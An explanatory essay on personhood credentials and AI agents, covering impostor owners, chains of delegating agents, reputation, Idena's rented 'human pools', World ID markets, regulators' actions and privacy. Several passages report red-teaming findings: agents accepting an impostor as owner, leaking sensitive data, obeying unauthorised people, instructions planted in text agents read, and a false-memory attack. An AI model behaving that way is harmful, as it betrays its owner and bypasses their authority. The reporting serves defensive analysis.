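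In one of the eleven main cases, an agent accepted an impostor as its owner when the impostor contacted it in a new channel. Agents also disclosed sensitive information and obeyed other people who had no authority over them. But some agents resisted manipulation or refused to help forge emails.

The experiment shows that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and had given the agents unusually free access to their computers. The models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, were also older than the best ones available by the end of 2026. Still, a more capable model might not be enough. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority, and no agent can verify who is giving it orders from a name alone.

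A credential for the agent would not solve this problem. If Rosa's agent accepted the developer's instructions because he called himself Rosa, it would still present her valid grant to the bank, and the bank would see nothing wrong. The agent would also have to verify that its instructions came from Rosa, perhaps by requiring her phone to sign any that involve money.

Otsuka and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. An attacker may steal an agent's credentials, or plant instructions in text that the agent reads, without changing the AI model. The credential remains genuine while the agent works for someone else. Tight limits make a hijacking less valuable, though they don't prevent it. Someone who took over Rosa's payment agent could only buy flour from the miller, for at most $240 in total, and only until tonight.

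### Copies and replacements

Agents are also easy to copy. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can run as many agents at once, and nobody can guarantee that an agent has only one copy unless its identity is tied to a piece of hardware. If a thousand copies of Rosa's agent have the same key, a website can't tell which is the original. AgentKit would still limit the damage at Exa, because all the copies would share Rosa's 100 free searches. But any copy could use up her allowance or do something in her name that she would have to explain.

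Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an owner could also register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly swap its model for a malicious one while keeping its name. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally behaves, its cryptographic keys and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. If the model were swapped, the agent's behaviour should no longer match its record.

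This could catch a crude replacement, but a malicious agent may be hard to distinguish from a legitimate one that is behaving unusually. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and an agent's behaviour changes when its owner gives it a new kind of work. A test strict enough to catch careful replacements would therefore often reject legitimate agents.

### Who is responsible after five hand-overs?

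The flour order is fairly easy to trace back to Rosa when only two agents are involved. Suppose instead that her shopping agent hires a purchasing service, whose agent uses a price-comparison agent, which relies on a currency agent, which instructs a payment agent. Somewhere in that chain, the order changes from 200 kilograms to 2,000.

Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single grant well but cannot verify a chain this long, and that no standard for doing so was in use in April 2026. As a result, nobody has the whole history. The purchasing service may know which agent hired it, but the bank at the far end sees only the last agent's credentials.

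Signed grants that carried Rosa's attestation to the bank would fix this part of the problem. They would be valuable evidence of who gave authority to whom, but they would not establish who should pay for the extra flour. Rosa approved a purchase, the purchasing service chose the other agents, and one of those agents made the mistake. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction had established rules on liability for autonomous agents.

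Chan and colleagues expect responsibility to be shared sometimes. If an employee's agent causes harm, the manager who reviewed its work and the company might also bear some of the blame. Many agents will act for companies from the start, so a system that recognised only individual people would have to make an employee stand in for the company.

### Why a bad reputation doesn't hurt an agent

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't work for AI agents as it does for sellers in online marketplaces. Marketplaces often manage without knowing exactly who their sellers are, because buyers leave ratings and a seller who cheats loses future business. If the same system worked for agents, nobody would have to trace them to people.

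A reputation does two jobs. It helps buyers predict how a seller will behave, and it punishes sellers who behave badly. Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Nowak and Sigmund on when strangers will keep cooperating:

q > c/b

Honesty can last only if q > c/b, where q is the chance that someone's reputation is known, c is what it costs them to behave well, and b is what that behaviour is worth to the other side. If giving honest weight costs a miller $10 and is worth $40 to a baker, bakers must know a miller's record more than a quarter of the time. Cheats who can freely return under a new name keep their records hidden, so bakers must either suspect every newcomer or let the cheats back in.

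Reputation is a weaker check on agents than on people. A dishonest miller who wants a fresh start has to move to another town and build a new business, but an agent's owner can delete it and start an identical one in seconds. The owner can also build up an agent's reputation quickly by having it complete many small, honest transactions within hours.

An agent's behavior is also harder to predict from its ratings. Ratings are useful only if the agent is still much the same as when it earned them, and its owner can change its model, instructions and memory without telling anyone. The Defiant reports that ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, grew from 337 agents at the start of 2026 to nearly 130,000 by March. Hu and colleagues point out that the standard attaches an agent's reputation to a wallet, so the reputation remains when the owner replaces the agent's software.

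Punishment that deters a person may not deter an AI agent. People dislike losing the respect of others, and usually remember it. An agent's model doesn't change when customers complain. The agent's memory can include the complaint, but the owner can erase it and attackers can alter it. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success. Deleting an agent doesn't remove the threat either, if another copy can take its place.

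Some writers call AI agents "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has separate identity states and gaps in memory. Courts have long struggled to decide who is responsible in such cases. The analogy adds little to their argument, which rests on how easily owners can copy and alter software.

The argument is strongest against ratings that belong to the agent alone. It is less convincing as a claim that reputation can't influence agents at all, because owners can respond to a bad reputation even if their software can't. If customers abandon a company's unreliable shopping agent, the company has a good reason to repair it. Hu and colleagues similarly say that a company's reputation matters, even though it has no body, because its shareholders can lose money and its executives can go to prison.

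### What a human anchor adds

By the same reasoning, tying agents to people should restore part of what reputation needs. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation system. A human anchor would help with some of them more than others:

| Condition | Agent alone | Agent tied to one person |
|---|---|---|
| The same party comes back | The owner can discard the agent | The person comes back, even with a different agent |
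| A new identity is expensive | It costs almost nothing | It is hard to get, if the issuer enforces its limit |
| Penalties hurt | The agent suffers no lasting loss | The person can lose money or access |
| Others learn from penalties | Separate copies learn nothing | Other owners can take notice |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | The owner can change the software | The owner can still change the software |

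If the developer's agents spam the Mill Street forum, the moderators can suspend the developer as well as the latest agent. This penalty works even if the agents feel no regret.

A human anchor adds least in the last row. Hu and colleagues raise the same objection to a proposal to attach a permanent, non-transferable token to each agent. The token would make an identity expensive, but the owner could still replace the model and instructions behind it. Likewise, Rosa's good record is evidence of how carefully she chooses and supervises her agents, but not of whether the one she installed this morning works. To address this, Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credential to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new assessment. They admit that it is unclear how small a change should count. If every change counted, an agent that constantly updates its own memory would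 need constant reassessment.

Hu and colleagues also expect that holding owners responsible will become less effective. They describe three levels. At the first, where most services are now, an identifiable operator can bear the consequences. At the second, the chain of agents is so long that the person at the top takes the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. At the third, there is no person at the top, because another agent launched the agent, its owner abandoned it, or it earns enough to pay for its own computing.

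A human anchor could help at the third level if services refused agents that had no living person behind them. Zagarella's draft would partly allow this, since a service could refuse any agent without a valid attestation. But the draft requires a recent biometric check only when the person makes the grant, not each time the agent acts. An abandoned agent would therefore keep its attestation until the grant expired, unless its owner or someone acting for the owner cancelled it first. Agents without an attestation could also still use services that didn't ask for one, so the requirement would have to be widespread.

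At the second level, a human anchor could make matters worse for honest people. If a payment agent that Rosa never chose starts spamming suppliers, they will block her credential. With a limit of one credential per person, she can't get another, and may lose access for something she neither did nor knew about. Suppliers could cancel the agent's grant first and suspend Rosa only if her agents kept causing trouble. That would be fairer to her, but it would let every dishonest owner offend a few times without serious consequences.

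## How can a human anchor be evaded?

The threat of losing a credential deters only people who want to keep it. A Mill Street resident who never goes online might lend theirs to the developer for a small fee, and the forum would count the developer's sockpuppet as another neighbour. People can also sell a credential outright, and others can steal it or force its owner to hand it over.

The best evidence of how far evasion can go comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that tried to give every person one account, one vote and an equal income.

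### Idena's human pools

*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena used puzzles rather than documents or body scans. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each of which involved recognising the order in which some pictures told a sensible story. Bots could not solve the puzzles at the time, though today's AI models might. Because everyone took the test at once, as Douceur's proof requires, one person could rarely maintain more than one account, and never more than about three.

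Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked up 20% of an account's earnings, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore do this after the sale.

Operators got round these defences by hiring people instead of buying accounts. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took payment in local currency to solve the puzzles or find others who would. Some operators used altered software that hid the private keys, so their workers may not have known they had accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering.

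Hiring people to do the work for Idena accounts was potentially very profitable. Idena paid each account a median of $14 a round for about 15 minutes' work. At the median hourly wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues cite, 15 minutes of work cost about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia. An operator who paid those wages could keep more than $13 of each $14.

Idena added watermarks to the puzzles to alert the workers, with little effect. In March 2021 it tried to bring the pools into the open instead. Accounts could now join a declared pool, which had to run only one computer but also got only one vote. Before the change, a pool with *a* accounts made this profit each round:

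a(c + m − t − n)

Here c is an account's reward for passing the test, m is its reward for helping to run the network, t is the cost of the worker's time, and n is the cost of running a computer. After the change, the profit was:

a(c + m − t) − n

A pool of 500 accounts now paid for one computer instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts that people ran alone fell from 62% to 27%.

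| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In each, they found signs that the operator held the members' private keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at the same moment. Payments between pools suggested that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate operators. These operators made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct participants but controlled about 40% of its accounts and 48% of its rewards. They averaged roughly 260 accounts each, and the top three had 19% of the network's accounts and 24% of its rewards.

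The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but it is less certain that the workers didn't understand what they were giving away. Two operators with about 14% of the accounts said that they paid people. For the others, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on the absence of advertising and customer complaints, which a legitimate service of that size would probably have produced. Some members may have handed over their keys knowingly, to save trouble. This matters for judging exploitation but not for counting people, since one operator controlled the accounts either way. The 40% may be too low, because the study did not examine 84 medium-sized pools.

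Idena's rule of one vote per pool protected its votes because the operators wanted money, and saving on computers was worth more to them than voting. The Mill Street developer wants votes, so would have kept the sixty accounts separate.

### World accounts for sale

World also pays people to enrol, and journalists have reported a trade in its accounts. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covered allegations that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite an allegation that the price was once $30.

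The accusations continued in 2026. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, thinks a black market in verified accounts has weakened World's claim to prove that someone is human. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million* reports prices as low as fifty cents an account. That figure is unconfirmed and may refer to accounts whose owners had passed an identity check other than the Orb's.

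None of these reports establishes how many World IDs have been sold. A more accurate Orb would not stop the sales, because a real person who is new to the system can pass the scan and then sell the credential.

World's method for replacing lost or stolen credentials would also make selling them less attractive. According to its white paper, a person can return to an Orb to have a World ID reissued, and a face check on the phone could confirm that the original owner is using the ID. A seller could then take a buyer's money and cancel the sold ID by having it reissued, so buyers should be willing to pay less. However, Ohlhaver and colleagues found that World had not introduced reissuing by December 2023, though it was a priority for 2024. Reissuing also offers little protection against a buyer who needs the account for only an hour.

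Ohlhaver and colleagues expect that if World does stop these sales, operators will start renting people, as they did on Idena.

### What do sixty people cost?

If each person can have only one account, anyone who wants many fake accounts has to pay for each one. Published prices give a rough idea of the total. The last two rows below use the rewards that Idena paid, assuming a round every two weeks. Operators probably paid their workers less than these rewards, so the actual rent may be lower.

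| What the attacker pays for | Price per account | Sixty accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American phone check | $0.26 | $16 | $260 |
| World ID, at the alleged price | $30 | $1,800 | $30,000 |
| A rented person, at $2 a round | $52 a year | $3,120 a year | $52,000 a year |
| A rented person, at $14 a round | $364 a year | $21,840 a year | $364,000 a year |

The cost of credentials deters an attacker only if each account costs more than it earns before the service closes it. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing model, needing a new $30 credential for every target would raise the smallest payoff worth pursuing from about $11 to about $2,400. That minimum would be only $35 if each account lasted for 100 targets, and about $13 if it lasted for 1,000. Like a phone check, the limit therefore works best on services that ban cheats quickly.

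The price of credentials is a weaker deterrent to someone who expects one large gain. If closing Mill Street would make the developer $100,000, $1,800 for sixty votes is a good investment. But the developer can't use credentials from Cambodia if the forum accepts only those from the town library. Sixty residents would have to agree to sell theirs, and anyone the developer approached might tell Rosa. A local issuer can therefore make cheating much harder than you would expect from the worldwide price.

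Services can also make evasion much easier by mistake. If a website lets one credential verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. Each new account would then require a few moments of someone's time instead of another person's credential.

### Pressure, bad issuers and honest credentials

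Some people are forced to lend their credentials. An employer might demand all employees' phones before a vote, or a relative might control a household's phones. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) lists coercion, theft and loss among the flaws of digital identity, and doubts that it can ever be secure enough to support democratic votes by itself. An Egyptian pool operator on Idena posted a video of children at work. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children had been paid or thought they were playing a game.

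A secret ballot protects voters from pressure by preventing them from proving how they voted, but it doesn't help if an employer holds their phones and casts their votes.

A corrupt issuer can create credentials with nobody behind them. If a librarian adds sixty keys to the library's list, the developer gets sixty valid credentials, and the forum can't distinguish them from those of real people. Adler and colleagues point out that issuers know the weaknesses of their own systems better than anyone, and that a trustworthy issuer can become less trustworthy when its staff change. They suggest independent audits.

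An auditor at the Mill Street library could check that the number of keys matches the number of licences used to enrol. This would expose keys issued without a licence, but a careful cheat could enter the licence numbers of residents who had never enrolled. The fraud might go unnoticed until the librarian refused to enrol one of those residents. Because the library does not record which key belongs to which licence, it might then have to cancel every credential and start again.

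Even if every credential is held by its rightful owner, that person may lie, as the North Korean remote workers did, or let AI write every post. A hijacked agent can also present a valid credential. Services that forbid AI accounts would still have to look for other signs of AI, such as an account that is active at all hours.

### Has AI broken the cryptography?

Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI could not get past the best cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that makes this assumption less safe. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the affected systems will need different cryptography, not just corrected code.

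The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

The statement does not name an algorithm or mention personhood credentials or zero-knowledge proofs, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge a credential, but it doesn't rule that out. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Many anonymous credentials and zero-knowledge proofs also use elliptic curves.

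US agencies have not settled how serious the problem is. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies issued a notice saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

An issuer could protect its signatures by moving to NIST's post-quantum standards. But those standards cover ordinary signatures and key exchange, not zero-knowledge proofs. Some zero-knowledge proofs depend on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, though they tend to be larger.

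Issuers would also have to switch to post-quantum cryptography before signatures can be forged. Rosa can use her old key to approve a new one only while nobody can forge her signature. After that, the library could not tell her request from a thief's, and everyone would have to return to the desk to register a new key. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

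Replacing all of the library's public keys would not restore lost privacy, because anyone who breaks the old keys can still link the accounts that people opened with them.

### Can a machine turn up in person?

The other assumption, that AI can't pass as a person offline, has held up better. Humanoid robots can walk and handle objects, but nobody has demonstrated one that a librarian would mistake for a human across a desk.

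A machine may be easier to fool than a human checker, such as a librarian, because it detects only what its sensors measure. World's white paper states that the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". Remote enrolment is weaker still. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly imitate a person turning their head on request during a video call, which used to be reasonable evidence of a live person.

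Idena's operators never had to build a machine that could pass as human, because hiring people was cheap. An AI agent with money could in principle hire people to enrol in the same way. The credentials would then no longer show who was in control, even if no robot could pass as human.

### Making people come back

If credentials expire every three months, anyone who buys one has to persuade the seller to renew it four times a year, which means paying the seller regularly instead of once. Frequent expiry may not be enough, though. Idena's members had to return every one to three weeks, and operators still controlled 40% of the accounts.

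Renewal also takes honest people's time. Fifteen minutes every two weeks adds up to six and a half hours a year, and that was for a test people could take at home. Visiting a library that often would be much harder for someone who lives far away or can't leave work, so a strict schedule would exclude some of the people it was meant to count.

A service can instead check who is present when it matters. Torpey reports that in October 2026 World made its check for Zoom calls available to all of Zoom's business customers. Some of the first financial firms to sign up had bought World's currency, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms, so their sign-ups are weak evidence that other companies want the check.

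Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal Security, objects that World ID is a "point-in-time verification system", according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication but some aren't buying it*. He has a commercial interest in the question, but the limitation is real, because a person can pass the check and then let an AI agent take over.

The phone is another weak point. World acknowledges in its white paper that a face check on a user's own phone can't guarantee that the camera images are genuine. Presence checks therefore make more sense as an extra precaution before a large bank transfer than as a requirement for every comment about Mill Street.

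### Cancelling a credential that nobody can trace

Suppose a thief copies the secret from Rosa's phone and uses it to join the local newspaper's website, where the secret produces the code 9306. When Rosa finds out, she asks the library to cancel her credential.

The library can do this only if it has recorded which key is hers, which it doesn't do in the basic design. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer that keeps identifying information for this purpose should encrypt it. They think keeping a link between a person and a credential might be worth the loss of privacy if there is only one issuer and it can't see where people use their credentials.

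With such a record, the library can remove Rosa's key from the list and stop the thief from opening more accounts. But the thief's account at the newspaper remains open. The newspaper has only the code 9306, and because the pseudonyms are designed to be unlinkable, neither it nor the library can tell that the code came from the cancelled key.

| Way to close the thief's account | Drawback |
|---|---|
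| The library keeps everyone's secrets and computes the code | It can trace every member across every website |
| Rosa computes the code from a back-up and asks the newspaper to block it | The thief has the same secret and can get her accounts blocked too |
| Every account must regularly prove that its key is still on the list | Everyone has more checks to pass, and the timing may identify Rosa |

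In the last case, suppose the library cancels only Rosa's key on Tuesday, and account 9306 is the only one to fail its check on Wednesday. Anyone who knows about the cancellation can guess that the account came from Rosa's credential. If her own accounts fail at the same time, that person can guess that they are hers too. The library could hide her by cancelling keys in monthly batches, but the thief might then keep the account for another month.

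Adler and colleagues note that when a credential is easy to replace, stealing it is less worthwhile because the thief won't have it for long. But easy replacement also makes it more tempting to falsely report a lost phone.

### What secure hardware can and cannot fix

A phone can keep its secret in a chip that uses the secret without releasing it. The thief would then have to steal Rosa's phone instead of copying a file, and a seller would have to hand over the phone. This requires everyone to own a suitable phone and to trust its manufacturer. Adler and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that proprietary hardware has no backdoor. The chip also would not have stopped Idena's operators, who could have supplied the phones themselves.

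Secure hardware can even help someone who buys votes. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite research showing that a voter could lock a key inside trusted hardware that restricts how it can be used to vote, then prove this to the buyer, who would no longer have to trust the voter to keep the bargain. Cryptographers have responded with "proofs of complete knowledge", in which voters prove that they can use their keys however they like. Such a proof shows that somebody can use the key freely, but not that this person is its rightful owner, so an Idena operator who held the workers' keys could have provided one.

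## What do human anchors mean for privacy and power?

Many measures that make credentials harder to steal or sell also give issuers more information about honest people. If the library records who owns each key so it can cancel stolen ones, a hacker, a court or a less scrupulous librarian could use the same record to look Rosa up.

Zafar and colleagues argue that some of this danger remains however good the cryptography is. Zero-knowledge proofs limit what Rosa reveals each time she uses her credential, but identifiable organisations would still be running a system that can check every human, and they or a government could later put it to another use. A new law can reverse a policy against tracking, but the system would be much harder to remove once most websites relied on it.

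Zafar and colleagues also object that a universal credential would require people to prove to each service that they are human, and a service could turn away anyone who didn't. Websites have generally presumed that their users are human and checked narrower claims, such as whether a payment card is valid. Zafar and colleagues leave open whether the change is acceptable, but they think better engineering can't settle the question. Websites already use CAPTCHAs to check that people are human, so the change is less complete than Zafar and colleagues suggest, although nobody needs an issuer's permission to attempt a CAPTCHA.

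### What could a later government learn?

Suppose a new mayor wants to know who has been criticising the town council on the Mill Street forum. The library has a list of licences and a list of keys, with nothing to connect them, and the forum has only codes. The mayor could seize all these records and still not learn who wrote the posts. Unlinkable pseudonyms are therefore good protection against a search of existing records.

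They are a weaker answer if the mayor can order changes to the software. An altered app could send the secret on Rosa's phone to the library, which could then identify her old posts as well as her new ones. A secure chip that never releases the secret would help, but an altered app could still request her code for a particular website from the chip.

Tools for Humanity, the developer of World, tells users that their biometric data stay on their own device. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) responded in a formal warning to the company, the *Advertencia* (2026), that this seems to mean the company's app on the device, over which the company keeps some control. Tools for Humanity has published the Orb's hardware design and much of its code, so outsiders can look for changes that harm privacy. That would make a secret change riskier, but it would not stop a government from ordering one openly.

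### One person, one account

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, likes zero-knowledge proofs but worries about combining them with a strict limit of one identity per person. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he points out that people who want to keep parts of their lives separate usually need several accounts. Rosa might post about bread under her own name and ask about debt from another account. Today an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts without much trouble.

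If the forum gives each credential only one account, Rosa has to use the same account to announce the bakery's opening hours and to ask about debt, so her neighbours will know who is asking. The forum could use separate codes for separate purposes, but Buterin expects most companies to choose whatever suits their business. People could then have less practical anonymity than they do now, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

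Someone with power over Rosa could also make her reveal her secret. Buterin notes that the United States has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could demand the same of job applicants. With ordinary accounts, Rosa can leave one out and hope nobody finds it. If she has to hand over her secret, an official can compute her code for any website and check whether an account there matches it.

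One possible defence is to have the phone and the website compute the code together, so that Rosa can't prove which account is hers without the website's help. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but not impossible. The defence also requires the website's operator to take part each time, which doesn't suit services that run automatically on a blockchain.

Pseudonyms can also fail without coercion. AI can link an account to its owner by comparing word choice, topics and posting times. In principle, 33 independent yes-or-no facts are enough to identify anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Someone who can open another account can recover from being identified more easily than someone limited to one.

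### How many identities should a person have?

Adler and colleagues suggested that a website might allow each person a few unlinked accounts, perhaps three. Buterin thinks any fixed number that everybody knows is risky. If everyone has exactly five identities, an official can demand all five and will know when one is missing. But if identities are unlimited and cheap, the developer gets his sixty votes.

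Buterin's solution is to make each extra identity more expensive than the last. Suppose one person has ten times as much money as another and can buy ten times as many votes. Each vote is also worth about ten times as much to the richer person, who has ten times as much at stake. The total benefit is therefore a hundred times as large. To offset this, the cost of N identities should grow in the same way:

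cost of N identities = N²

| Number of identities | Cost at $1 each | Cost under Buterin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 60 | $60 | $3,600 |

Rosa would pay an extra $3 for a second identity, while the developer would pay $3,600 in total for sixty. But to charge exactly these prices, someone would have to know how many identities each person already had, which is what pseudonyms are supposed to hide.

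Buterin therefore proposes approximating the rule with many kinds of issuer. Most people can easily get a few forms of identification, such as a passport and an account with a large technology company, but each additional one takes more effort. Nobody can be sure how many Rosa has, so it is harder to make her reveal them all. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, which cites Buterin's work, similarly describes a person with one identity for voting, another for financial transactions and a third for posting under a pseudonym, each based on a different source.

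Protecting privacy this way makes the count less accurate, as in any system with several issuers. The moderators could limit the damage by accepting only the library's credential for the vote on Mill Street, but credentials from several issuers for discussion, where an occasional second account does little harm.

Competition among issuers protects people only while no issuer dominates. If nearly everyone had a World ID, websites could stop accepting anything else. Buterin considers this the biggest risk from projects that try to be universal. He would prefer them to help start networks in which people vouch for one another. Those networks could then grow without a central issuer.

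### Would using a credential be optional?

Rules that make people post under their real names could deter bots, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that they would endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and checking them again from time to time, in case someone has taken over their accounts. A clerk in a planning office could then post on a forum, without giving a name, that a developer had bribed an official. The clerk would still have to trust the system, though, and few people can check a zero-knowledge proof for themselves, so some whistleblowers might stay silent even if they were safe.

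Even if credentials were optional, people who distrust them would find it harder to go without one as more people enrolled, because accounts without credentials would become more suspicious. Suppose the forum has 400 real residents and the developer's 60 sockpuppets, and none of the sockpuppets has a credential. If 40 residents have enrolled, 60 of the 420 accounts without credentials are fake, or one in seven. If 380 have enrolled, 60 of the remaining 80 are fake, or three in four. The moderators would then have a good reason to restrict accounts without credentials, which would leave the last 20 residents little choice but to enrol.

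Supporters reply that people may have even less choice without personhood credentials, because websites will demand full identification instead. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, argued that a world without proof of personhood was more likely to be controlled by centralised identity systems, money, small closed communities or some mixture of these. This is plausible, since phone checks and CAPTCHAs are getting weaker and websites will want a replacement.

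However, websites may not choose a more private option even if one exists. A company that profits from knowing its customers' names may ask for passports anyway. Data protection law could give it a reason not to. The AEPD's warning restates the European legal principle that an organisation must choose the least intrusive of several equally effective measures. A forum that only needed to count its members might find it hard to justify collecting their passports. An issuer might likewise find it hard to justify scanning irises if checking documents worked as well.

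### China's network identity

China has a system that hides names from websites but not from the state. Chinese law has required many online services to check their users' real identities since 2017. Rules that took effect in July 2025 established a national network identity service. People register with an identity document and a face scan, and receive a "network number" of letters and digits and an electronic certificate. They can use these to pass a website's identity check without giving the website their name or identity card number.

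This could protect people from careless or dishonest companies. But the state service can link each number to a person, so an official who obtains the number behind a post can look up who wrote it.

| System | Does the website learn the person's name? | Can the issuer work out which accounts are theirs? |
|---|---|---|
| Passport upload | Yes | Yes, if the website shares its records |
| China's network identity | Not necessarily | Yes, if the website shares its records |
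| Personhood credential | No | No, unless it obtains the secret on the phone |

Using the Chinese service is officially voluntary, but someone who declines it still has to satisfy the real-name rules, usually by giving identifying details to each website. The choice determines who holds the information, and neither option makes the person anonymous to the authorities.

China's service shows that a government can offer people privacy from companies while keeping the ability to identify them itself. An issuer of personhood credentials that began recording its members' secrets would create much the same arrangement. China did not build its service by corrupting such a credential, however, so it isn't an example of the repurposing that Zafar and colleagues fear.

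### What have regulators done about World?

World's iris scans have led to orders from data protection authorities and courts on several continents. These are some of the main ones:

| Place | Date | Action | Main legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Three-month halt | Poor information, scans of minors, difficulty withdrawing consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop scanning | Excessive collection and long storage |
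| South Korea | September 2024 | Fine of about 1.1 billion won | Poor information and transfers of data abroad |
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | Order to provide proper deletion | People's right to have their data erased |
| Brazil | January 2025 | Ban on paying for scans | Payment could prevent free consent |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Court order to delete biometric data | Inadequate risk assessment and paid consent |
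| Colombia | October 2025, final in June 2026 | Permanent closure and deletion | Invalid consent, poor information and security |
| Spain | February 2026 | Warning before a planned relaunch | Possible breaches of EU rules on biometric data |

In an early case, Spain temporarily banned World's eye scans over concerns about how it handled personal data, according to Spain in English's *Spain puts temporary ban on Worldcoin eyeball scans, over privacy concerns* (2024). World's payments for scans later became central to the case in Colombia, where it had scanned thousands of people since the first half of 2024. The Colombian regulator ordered World to close less than two months after it opened its largest shop in Bogotá, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

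*Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the regulator rejected the companies' appeals. The regulator held that consent to biometric processing must be free and "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives". It also found that World had not explained its purposes clearly, had no procedure for handling people's requests about their data, and lacked adequate security for such sensitive information.

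Zafar and colleagues are only partly right to interpret actions of this kind as objections to the concentration of biometric power itself, which World could not fix by complying better. World could fix some of the problems by no longer paying people, writing a clearer privacy policy and setting up a procedure for requests. But the Colombian regulator also decided that encrypting iris data or splitting it into fragments does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. World would find this problem much harder to fix, because the purpose of a uniqueness check is to single people out.

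World tried to address earlier criticisms before returning to Spain. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would open a site in Barcelona and test rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. It also argued that its new method of splitting and comparing iris codes avoided transferring or storing sensitive personal data.

The AEPD was not convinced by Tools for Humanity's argument that it did not aim to identify anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data partly by whether they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The agency said an iris code appears to meet that definition if it shows that a person has not enrolled before, even with no name attached. It also thought the company had not properly justified the need for the scans or considered a less intrusive alternative.

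To issue the warning, the AEPD needed to show only that World's planned scans might break the law. The warning was not a fine or a finding that World had done so, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* points out. World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

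Orders to delete data conflict with limiting each person to one credential. If World completely erases a Colombian's iris code, it can no longer recognise that person, who could then enrol again in another country. To recognise them, it would have to keep some information about their body. An issuer can reduce this conflict by letting credentials expire and re-enrolling everyone, but people would then have to return for another scan.

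Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Spain's AEPD also fined Yoti, another identity company, €950,000 over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would receive no more updates, and an appeal could return it to Spanish stores. Strict enforcement protects people from careless issuers, but it may also leave fewer issuers, which makes it harder to prevent any one from dominating.

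### Who gains?

Issuers gain the power to decide who can take part, and they may be able to charge a fee for each check. Platforms would find it easier to enforce bans and could probably charge advertisers more for an audience of verified people. But they might also lose money. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that platforms' revenue depends on, so platforms have mixed incentives to remove them.

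Well-known people may benefit as well. If AI-written posts fill social media, readers and ranking software may rely more on follower counts and verification badges. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect this to shift attention towards celebrities, politicians and large brands. A badge that only some people could get would add to this advantage, but a credential available to everyone could reduce it, because Rosa would have the same proof of personhood as a film star.

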